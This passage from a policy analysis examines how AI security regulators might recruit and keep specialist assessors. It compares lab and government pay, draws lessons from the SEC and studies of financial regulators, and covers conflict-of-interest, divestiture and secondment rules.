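It is much harder to tell whether the SEC's staff got better. Donaldson said the SEC had refused to hire people "simply to fill chairs", which suggests that it left posts empty rather than lower its standards. But GAO reported in *Some Progress Made on Strategic Human Capital Management* (2006) that the SEC did not formally evaluate whether its staffing strategies were helping it meet its goals. In 2013 GAO concluded that the SEC's organizational culture hindered its ability to fulfill its mission.

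The SEC's best-known failure also came after the raise. Its staff examined or investigated Bernard Madoff's investment firm several times, including in 2005 and 2006, but missed the multibillion-dollar fraud he confessed to in 2008. The case shows that well-paid inspectors can still miss what they are looking for, which is a serious risk in work as specialized as judging defenses against state attackers. One failure doesn't prove, however, that the average employee was no better than before the raise.

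### Studies of pay and performance

The most detailed economic study, *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026), examines how regulators are paid rather than how much. It covers nine financial agencies that replaced nearly automatic raises with performance pay between 1981 and 2006, including the SEC in 2002. Using payroll records for 31,871 employees, it compares departures at each agency, from three years before its reform to three years after, with departures over the same years at agencies that had not made the change.

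Performance pay increased departures by 43 to 57 percent relative to the average rate. Nearly all of the increase came from people under 60, so retirement doesn't explain it. Departures rose most where staff thought evaluations were less transparent, and among people with few colleagues in comparable jobs. Those who stayed became 62 to 68 percent more likely to help draft at least one regulatory document in a given year, though the number of documents is a poor measure of their quality.

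The design is strong because the same pattern followed reforms at different agencies in different years. But the reforms did not significantly change average pay across the nine agencies, so the study can't measure the effect of a raise. The SEC was unusual in raising pay and tying it to merit at the same time, and the effects of the two changes may have partly canceled out. In a July 2026 summary of the work, Chen and colleagues report that higher government pay reduces turnover in their economic model. This is weaker evidence than their main result because it depends on the model's assumptions about how regulators choose between jobs.

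Promotion can motivate regulators too. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2021) studies the SEC's enforcement lawyers from 2002 to 2017. Lawyers who had more to gain from promotion took part in more enforcement, especially against severe misconduct, and in tougher settlements. The study compares lawyers within the same office and rank, and uses salary changes caused by a switch to a new pay system. It is good evidence about effort but doesn't address who stays at the SEC.

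The lesson for a team of security assessors is to offer high fixed salaries and be wary of large bonuses. Most assessors would have few comparable colleagues, and their manager would seldom learn whether a verdict was right, because a theft of model weights might never be discovered. Performance pay caused the most people to leave under these conditions.

### Regulators who leave for the firms they supervised

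People disagree about how the prospect of a private job affects regulators' work. Some think regulators go easy on firms that might hire them, while others think they enforce the rules harder, because firms will pay for people who have shown they understand the rules and can find violations.

The clearest evidence of leniency toward future employers comes from outside finance. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner decides many similar applications alone, so favoritism is easy to practice and for researchers to detect.

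Evidence from financial regulators mostly supports the second view. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, although lawyers in Washington showed some signs of leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what one would expect if firms were rewarding leniency.

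Firms that hire former regulators may also become safer. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms reduced their borrowing relative to their assets after such hires, partly by paying lower dividends. They found no such change when the hire came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. This is evidence that former regulators bring useful knowledge. It can't show how strict they were before they left, and a firm might hire a regulator because it had already decided to take fewer risks.

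The reassuring findings may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, a bank examiner has hundreds of possible employers, but there are only about five frontier labs, so an assessor who wants to work for one has probably inspected it or expects to. Second, a lawyer wins a difficult case in public, where every law firm can see it, but a security assessment has to stay secret, so often only the lab that received a harsh verdict would know how skilled the assessor was. That lab might well hire the assessor if it wants to fix its defenses, but not if it resents the verdict.

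Regulators also lose more staff during booms. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which banks hire the best people away from regulators during booms. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators did leave for the private sector in good times. AI is booming now, and the government wants to hire its assessors before the boom ends.

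### How the pay gap compares with AI

A typical regulator who leaves for the private sector roughly doubles their pay. Chen and colleagues matched 904 former financial regulators to career records and found that they earned about $135,000 on average in government, in 2023 dollars. Their first private jobs paid over $205,000 in salary and nearly $300,000 in total. A data company estimated the private figures from job title, employer and location.

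The table compares that with the AI figures used earlier. It adds pension contributions of 15 percent to government salaries. The $268,000 salary is the estimate above for a senior SEC specialist.

| Government job | Private job | Government total | Private total | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average financial regulator who left | First private job | $155,000 | $300,000 | 1.9 |
| CAISSI at its $197,200 ceiling | Mid-level Anthropic engineer | $227,000 | $520,000 | 2.3 |
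| CAISSI at its $197,200 ceiling | Anthropic engineer on $1 million | $227,000 | $1,000,000 | 4.4 |
| AI agency paying $268,000 | Mid-level Anthropic engineer | $308,000 | $520,000 | 1.7 |
| AI agency paying $268,000 | Anthropic engineer on $1 million | $308,000 | $1,000,000 | 3.2 |

For mid-level specialists, the pay gap is less extreme than the labs' reputation suggests. They would earn 1.7 times as much at a lab as at an AI agency with SEC-style pay, a slightly smaller multiple than departing financial regulators gained. This slightly understates the gap, because it compares a senior government salary with a mid-level private one. A senior engineer would earn more than three times even the higher government salary, and the SEC's experience gives no reason to think that a raise of 8 percent, or even 36 percent, would make much difference.

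The SEC aimed to match the pay of other regulators, whose staff did almost the same work for more money. It never tried to match private pay, which it said it could not and should not do. The nearest equivalent for an AI agency is to match the pay of defense contractors and the better-paid parts of government, such as Homeland Security's cyber service. A salary of $268,000 would match what many specialists could earn there.

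A bigger difference is the supply of qualified people. The US has well over a million accountants and auditors, yet SEC advertisements for staff accountants often drew fewer than ten applicants. Far fewer people understand how state attackers work, and many of them learned it in secret government jobs, so an agency that raises pay may mainly draw them from other agencies. The SEC could also train its own recruits, though it estimated that a new employee reached no more than half of full productivity after one year and four-fifths after two. An assessor who needs a security clearance would take longer to become productive.

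### Whether fees could fund AI oversight

Fees charged to the labs would easily raise enough money. Paying 25 assessors at Homeland Security's highest ceiling would cost $10.9 million a year. Split equally among five labs, that is about $2.2 million each, or less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The fee would also have to cover travel, equipment and support staff, but even ten times as much would be a trivial expense for a large lab.

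The SEC's experience shows that Congress would need to grant three separate powers: to charge the fee, to spend the money without a yearly appropriation, and to set pay outside the General Schedule. For decades the SEC could charge fees but had neither of the other powers, and its staff kept leaving. When it gained the power to set pay, it still had to wait for Congress to appropriate the money.

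A regulator that relies on very few fee payers can become too deferential to them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, got more than a tenth of its income from one of them, Washington Mutual. That bank failed in 2008, and a Senate investigation later criticized the office for being too deferential to it. Congress abolished the office in 2010. With about five frontier labs, each would pay around a fifth of an AI regulator's fees. The risk is smaller if the law fixes the amount and labs can't choose their regulator. Savings banks could switch to a different charter and pay a different regulator.

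## What a specialist gives up by moving from a lab to a regulator

A security engineer who chose CAISI over Anthropic would give up about $1.2 million over four years, more than half of what the lab would pay. One who chose the EU AI Office would give up about $1.7 million. An engineer already working at a lab would also lose any unvested shares, and would usually have to sell the rest before inspecting that lab. Some temporary arrangements avoid the pay cut, but the engineer then has another employer or clients whose interests can conflict with the regulator's.

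### Four years' pay for one engineer

The engineer in this example has eight years' experience and any clearance the job requires, and will start in late 2026 and stay for four years. The lab pays a $320,000 salary and an $800,000 grant of shares, the package assumed earlier for a mid-level Anthropic engineer.

That salary is the bottom of the range Anthropic advertised in August for an engineer to protect its staff's devices and accounts. It also fits OpenAI's ranges of $266,000 to $385,000 in *Security Engineer Insider Threat Detection and Response* and $266,000 to $445,000 in *Software Engineer Infrastructure Security*. The size of the stock grant is less certain. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, which relies on self-reported pay, gives an average of $250,000 a year for senior software engineers, compared with the $200,000 assumed here.

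The other assumptions are:

- Nobody gets a raise or a bonus, and all figures are before tax.
- Government totals include employer pension contributions, at 15 percent of salary in the US and at the published rates in the UK and EU. The lab totals include none, so they are slightly too low.
- A pound is worth $1.33 and a euro $1.18.
- The lab sets the grant at the $83 listing price, and a quarter of the shares vest each year. "Doubled" means that the shares trade at $166 throughout.
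- The contractor pays between the survey averages for cleared IT security staff and cleared IT managers. Respondents reported total compensation, so the table adds no pension.
- The $220,000 CTMS salary is a guess, because DHS doesn't publish what its experienced specialists earn.

| Employer | Total per year | Four years | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, shares worth nothing | $320,000 | $1.28 million | Most nationalities, with a visa |
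| Lab, share price unchanged | $520,000 | $2.08 million | Most nationalities, with a visa |
| Lab, share price doubled | $720,000 | $2.88 million | Most nationalities, with a visa |
| Cleared contractor | $143,000–$168,000 | $0.57–$0.67 million | US citizens |
| CTMS, $220,000 salary | $253,000 | $1.01 million | US citizens |
| CTMS, standard ceiling | $336,000 | $1.34 million | US citizens |
| CAISSI, pay ceiling | $227,000 | $0.91 million | US citizens |
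| UK AISI, Level 7 | $222,000 | $0.89 million | Almost any nationality; clearances require UK residence |
| AI Office, contract grade 14 | $101,000 | $0.41 million | EU citizens |
| AI Office, temporary grade AD7 | $159,000 | $0.63 million | EU citizens |

The lab's salary alone is higher than every government offer in the table except CTMS at its standard ceiling. Even if the shares became worthless, the engineer would earn 41 percent more at the lab than at CAISSI's ceiling. The risk of holding equity is therefore a poor reason to take the government job, though the risk is real. Kramer points out that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on their second day, about a fifth below their opening price. The doubled price is also plausible, because a grant made at the May 2026 valuation had gained about that much by December 4.

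The contractor's pay looks low because the table compares its average salary with the governments' maximums. CAISI and UK AISI might not offer their top salaries to someone with eight years' experience, while a contractor might pay far more than its average for someone who understands state attackers. This makes the table much less reliable for comparing governments with contractors than for showing that labs pay more than governments.

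The gap is much wider for a staff-level engineer. Anthropic offers $405,000 to $485,000 for one such post, which asks for at least eight years' experience. The lower salary plus the $426,404 a year in stock that InterviewPal reports for lead engineers comes to $3.3 million over four years, more than three and a half times CAISSI's maximum. Stock pay at OpenAI averages $1.5 million per worker (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), but this average, like Anthropic's, is a poor guide to what a security engineer gets.

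Low taxes in Brussels don't narrow the pay gap much. A grade 14 contract agent who moved there would take home about $269,000 over four years. The lab engineer would keep about $1.25 million even if 40 percent of their total pay went to tax.

Nobody with a single nationality could take every job in the table. An American couldn't join the AI Office, and for at least the first few years could do only the work at UK AISI that doesn't require the higher British clearances. A British engineer hasn't been able to join the AI Office since the UK left the EU. A German engineer at a San Francisco lab could move to the AI Office in Brussels for about a fifth of the pay, or to UK AISI in London for about two-fifths, but couldn't work for CAISI or through CTMS.

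### What happens to unvested shares

Anthropic's stock grants seem to start vesting sooner than the usual one year. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety concerns, told Axios that staff had to stay six months for any stock to vest and that he had left after four.

In the earlier example, an engineer who quit after 18 months gave up about 6,000 shares, worth roughly $690,000 on December 4. Adding this sum to the gap in the table would count the shares twice, because the table already treats them as pay for each year's work. But existing employees often have more to lose than new recruits, because the lab granted their shares at a lower price.

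Some specialists have large sums in stock at stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts about 1.03 billion restricted stock units that staff had not yet earned at the listing. At $83 each, they were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee. The prospectus doesn't show how this stock is distributed, and a mid-level engineer hired in 2026 presumably holds far less than the average. At least 400 early hires each had $100 million or more in total, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026). People who helped build the lab's defenses from the beginning could be the best assessors, and they may also have the most to give up.

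A company that hires from a competitor often gives the new employee a signing award to replace the shares they lose. Governments can replace little of the loss. DHS could offer a recruitment bonus of 20 percent of salary. For someone earning $220,000, that is $44,000, or about 6 percent of the forfeited $690,000.

US ethics rules discourage a lab from letting a departing employee's unvested shares vest early as a favor. If a former employer makes a special payment of more than $10,000 to someone because they are joining the government, that person must generally stay out of matters involving that employer for two years. Federal law also forbids private employers from topping up a government employee's salary.

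### Conflicts from shares the engineer keeps

US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances. Shares that a spouse or minor child owns count too. An exemption has long covered holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company, which is about 130 Anthropic shares at the December 4 price. The engineer who left after 18 months would have 3,600. Unless the agency granted a waiver, they would have to sell most of those shares or recuse themselves from Anthropic's assessment.

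Recusal works badly in a small team. With about five frontier labs, an assessor who kept Anthropic shares would miss a fifth of the inspections and might also be unable to help write security standards that apply to every lab. The problem is worse because people often move between labs. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a regulator that hired someone like him after their Anthropic shares had vested could face conflicts at two labs. Shares in Alphabet or Amazon can also create a conflict because both companies have invested in Anthropic. If an assessor's spouse works at a lab, recusal may be the only solution, because the spouse can't sell unvested shares.

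An engineer who sells their shares in a lab usually still has to wait before inspecting it. Federal impartiality rules generally keep new employees away from matters in which a recent employer is a party until a year after they left it, though the agency can make an exception. An engineer who left Anthropic for CAISI in December 2026 normally couldn't assess Anthropic's defenses until December 2027, even if no one else at CAISI knew them better.

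The lock-up could also delay the sale. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 results. A recruit who joined a regulator before then might have to wait to sell the rest.

### Postponing tax on a forced sale

A federal employee who has to sell can postpone some of the tax through a certificate of divestiture. The Office of Government Ethics, which issues these certificates, says that reducing the tax burden helps attract and keep highly qualified staff. The procedure has four steps:

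1. An ethics official at the agency asks for the certificate and explains why the employee has to sell. In the Department of Justice's *Certificate of Divestiture*, a template for such requests, the reason is that the employee helps make policy that could affect the companies.
2. The employee waits for the certificate. The Office of Government Ethics can't issue one for property that the employee has already sold, so a recruit who sells early to avoid a conflict loses the benefit.
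3. The employee sells the shares and has 60 days to reinvest the money in "permitted property", which means US government bonds or approved diversified funds. Under the U.S. Code's *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, the employee owes tax at this point only on gains that they don't reinvest.
4. The employee pays the postponed tax when they eventually sell the new investments.

A certificate is worth little to a recent hire because it postpones tax only on capital gains. The US taxes restricted stock units as wages when the employee receives the shares, so the capital gain is only the rise in their value after that. Suppose the engineer's 3,600 shares were worth $83 each on receipt and $114.44 at sale. The gain would be about $113,000, and at a combined tax rate of 25 percent the certificate would postpone about $28,000 of tax.

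The certificate could be worth a hundred times as much to an early employee. Anthropic's outstanding options cost an average of $2.91 a share to exercise. Someone who bought 100,000 shares at that price years ago, when they were worth little more, would have a gain of about $11.2 million and could postpone about $2.8 million in tax. Someone who exercised the same options in December 2026 would benefit much less, because the tax authorities usually treat the profit from exercising options as ordinary income, and a certificate can't postpone tax on that.

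The UK and the EU leave more to a manager's judgment than the US does. British civil servants must declare any shares whose value they could raise through their official position, and their department can tell them to sell. EU staff can't keep a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake's nature or size might impair their independence. Neither has an equivalent of the US certificate of divestiture, so a sale can lead to an immediate tax bill wherever the seller pays capital gains tax.

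### Limits on going back to a lab

US law mostly restricts what former officials can do for a new employer rather than which employer they can join, so an assessor could leave CAISSI and start at a lab within days. They could never represent the lab before the government in a specific case they had worked on, and for two years after leaving they couldn't do so in cases that had been under their official responsibility. Former officials whose basic pay was about $197,000 or more generally also can't lobby their old agency for a year. CAISSI's ordinary pay ceiling is very close to that threshold, so an assessor on a special higher salary would usually face this restriction too.

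An assessor must also stop working on a lab's case once they start discussing a job there. If two members of a small team were discussing jobs with the same lab, the team might struggle to finish the assessment.

Bank supervisors face a stricter rule. For one year after leaving the government, a senior examiner can't take paid work from a bank they recently examined. Copying this rule for AI would make it harder for a lab to reward a lenient verdict with a job. It would also discourage engineers who want to spend only a few years in government, and research on financial regulators gives little support for a long ban. A one-year ban on joining a lab that the assessor has personally inspected seems a reasonable compromise, because the assessor could still work for other labs.

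For one or two years after they leave, depending on seniority, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. The government can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby it. EU staff must report new jobs for two years after they leave. If a job is related to their last three years of work and could conflict with the EU's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. A six-month wait would cost the engineer $260,000 in lab pay, more than a year's total compensation at UK AISI.

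### Borrowing an expert from another employer

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies such as CAISSI borrow staff from universities, research centers, and state, local and tribal governments, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Frontier labs don't qualify, so CAISSI can't use the act to borrow their staff. The home employer usually keeps paying the salary, and the agency repays some or all of it.

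Pay for an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) can exceed the federal pay ceiling. The Department of the Army's *IPA Program Guidance* (2016) allows salaries above the top rate for senior political appointees, now $253,100, if an assistant secretary approves them in writing. CAISI couldn't rely on the Army's guidance, but the example suggests that the Act itself doesn't impose the ordinary ceiling.

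Borrowing an expert still creates conflicts of interest. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers people on loan, and it counts their employer's finances as well as their own. A nonprofit research institute that came to depend on donations from Anthropic's founders, for example, would have a reason to want the company to do well. The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which Fore estimates could exceed $100 billion. A regulator should therefore ask any organization that lends it an expert where its funding comes from.

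The Act is also a poor way to recruit permanent staff. *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, archived guidance on the program, allows borrowed experts to supervise federal employees but tells agencies not to offer the experts permanent jobs.

CAISI could also use the program to send one of its own assessors to a university or research center for a year of training. According to the eCFR, the assessor would then owe the government a year of service. An assessor who left early would have to repay the agency's share of the costs, excluding salary and benefits. That penalty might be too small to stop a lab from hiring them.

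The American Bar Association's *Overview of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act* calls exchanges under the act "very successful" in bringing scientific and technical skills into government. This is hard to verify because, as GAO found, OPM doesn't have complete data on the program and doesn't know how often agencies use it.

### Loans from companies

Under the Pentagon's exchange program, the lab would keep paying the engineer the full $520,000. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021) explains that the company can't recover the salary through federal contracts. Participants must disclose their finances and follow federal ethics rules.

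The program couldn't easily supply assessors from labs, even if Congress extended it to CAISSI. Participants can't see "nonpublic information of business value", which would almost certainly include a rival lab's security plan, since the plan describes how the rival builds and runs its systems. Participants also can't do "inherently governmental" work unless the secretary asks them to, and judging whether a company complies with the law may well count as such work. They could still teach government assessors how a lab's systems work.

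### Secondments in the UK and the EU

UK AISI takes some staff on secondment, or temporary loan, and warns that their benefits may differ from those of direct employees. The home employer normally keeps paying the person, and the host may reimburse it. GCHQ is the most useful potential lender because its specialists already have clearances and know how states attack networks. They would keep roughly their present pay and have no lab shares to sell. But intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret in order to exploit them. A GCHQ secondee could find one of these flaws in a lab's systems and be unable to tell the lab.

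The European Commission can borrow experts from national governments, which continue to pay their salaries while the Commission adds a daily allowance. That would let the AI Office use cyber specialists who would not accept a grade 14 salary. These experts could have divided loyalties when judging a company that their own government wants to promote, as a French official might with the developer Mistral. The Commission could reduce this problem by assigning such cases to experts from other countries.

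### Part-time appointments

The Tech Force Reserve is only a proposal, but US agencies can already hire an expert as a "special government employee" for up to 130 days a year and pay them for the days they work. The agencies would need to avoid experts whose firms work for the labs.

The tax rules are worse for part-time experts. A conflict of interest can force them to sell shares, but as special government employees they are ineligible for certificates of divestiture, so they would owe the full tax immediately. An early lab employee with a gain of $11 million would have a strong reason to refuse a 130-day appointment, or to accept one only for work on other labs. Congress could fix this by making part-time experts eligible too.

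### What specialists say about government work

AI specialists are more open to working with the government than some public disputes suggest. In a 2020 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Aiken, Kagan and Page asked about 160 AI professionals at US companies how they viewed research funded by the Defense Department. More than three-quarters were positive or neutral. Interesting research problems were among the main reasons to accept such work, and discomfort with how the military might use it was a common reason to refuse.

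The sample was small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The questions were about projects people could do while working for a company, so respondents didn't have to imagine losing half their pay. The study is useful evidence about attitudes but is weak evidence of how many specialists would take a government job.

People who have left a regulator put more emphasis on money, as GAO's 2001 survey of the SEC showed. Their stated reasons can also mislead, since it is easier to tell a former employer that you wanted a higher salary than that you disliked your manager.

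### What people do when they have a choice

Field experiments avoid this problem because they measure what people do. No published field experiment covers AI security specialists, but two good ones cover other public jobs.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government recruitment drive that randomly offered 3,750 pesos a month in some places and 5,000 in others. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on tests of ability and were at least as motivated to serve the public. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. This is strong evidence against the common worry that higher pay attracts public servants who care only about money. But the experiment tested a one-third raise on modest salaries, which is very different from competing with a lab that pays more than twice as much.

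In *More Than Public Service* (2018), Linos tested postcards that encouraged residents of Chattanooga, Tennessee, to join the police. Messages about serving the community made no detectable difference. People whose postcard stressed the challenge of the job or its career benefits were about three times as likely to apply as people who received the standard postcard. A regulator could test this cheaply by sending engineers two versions of an advertisement, one about protecting the country and one about how hard it is to stop a state attacker.

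A regulator also can't assume that people with a sense of mission will prefer it to a lab. Anthropic asks for "passion for AI safety" in its advertisement for staff-level security engineers, and it offers to match some donations of equity. An engineer who wanted to do as much good as possible could stay at the lab and donate the $293,000 a year they would lose by taking CAISSI's best offer. To choose CAISSI, they would have to believe that their work there would do more good than that donation. This is quite plausible for one of the few people who can judge a lab's defenses, but less so for an ordinary engineer.

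Some specialists give up a lot of money to act on their principles. Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity when he resigned, and the senior researchers who joined UK AISI and CAISI presumably took large pay cuts. These examples don't show how common such people are.

### Secrets, computing power and working conditions

Access to secret information may be the best thing a regulator can offer experts on hardware tampering or foreign espionage. At a government agency, a cleared assessor could read intelligence about how states steal models and compare the defenses of several labs, while a lab engineer normally sees only one lab from the inside. No good survey has measured how much people value this access. Because the work is secret, the assessor also can't publish it or describe it to a future employer.

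Model testers need computing power for experiments, so it probably matters more to them than to security assessors. The AI Security Institute also gives its staff conference funding and five days off a year for learning.

Slow hiring can lose people who want the job, as the AI Office found when applicants took other work while they waited. Management affects whether people stay once they are hired. Departures from financial regulators rose after the regulators switched to performance pay. This increase is better evidence than an exit survey because it comes from payroll records.

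Job security used to be one of the government's main advantages over private employers, but the cuts at CISA and the removal of CAISI's director after four days have weakened it. Khanna wrote that many people believed the director was removed because of hostility toward Anthropic. If so, the lab experience that makes an engineer valuable to a regulator could also get them dismissed.
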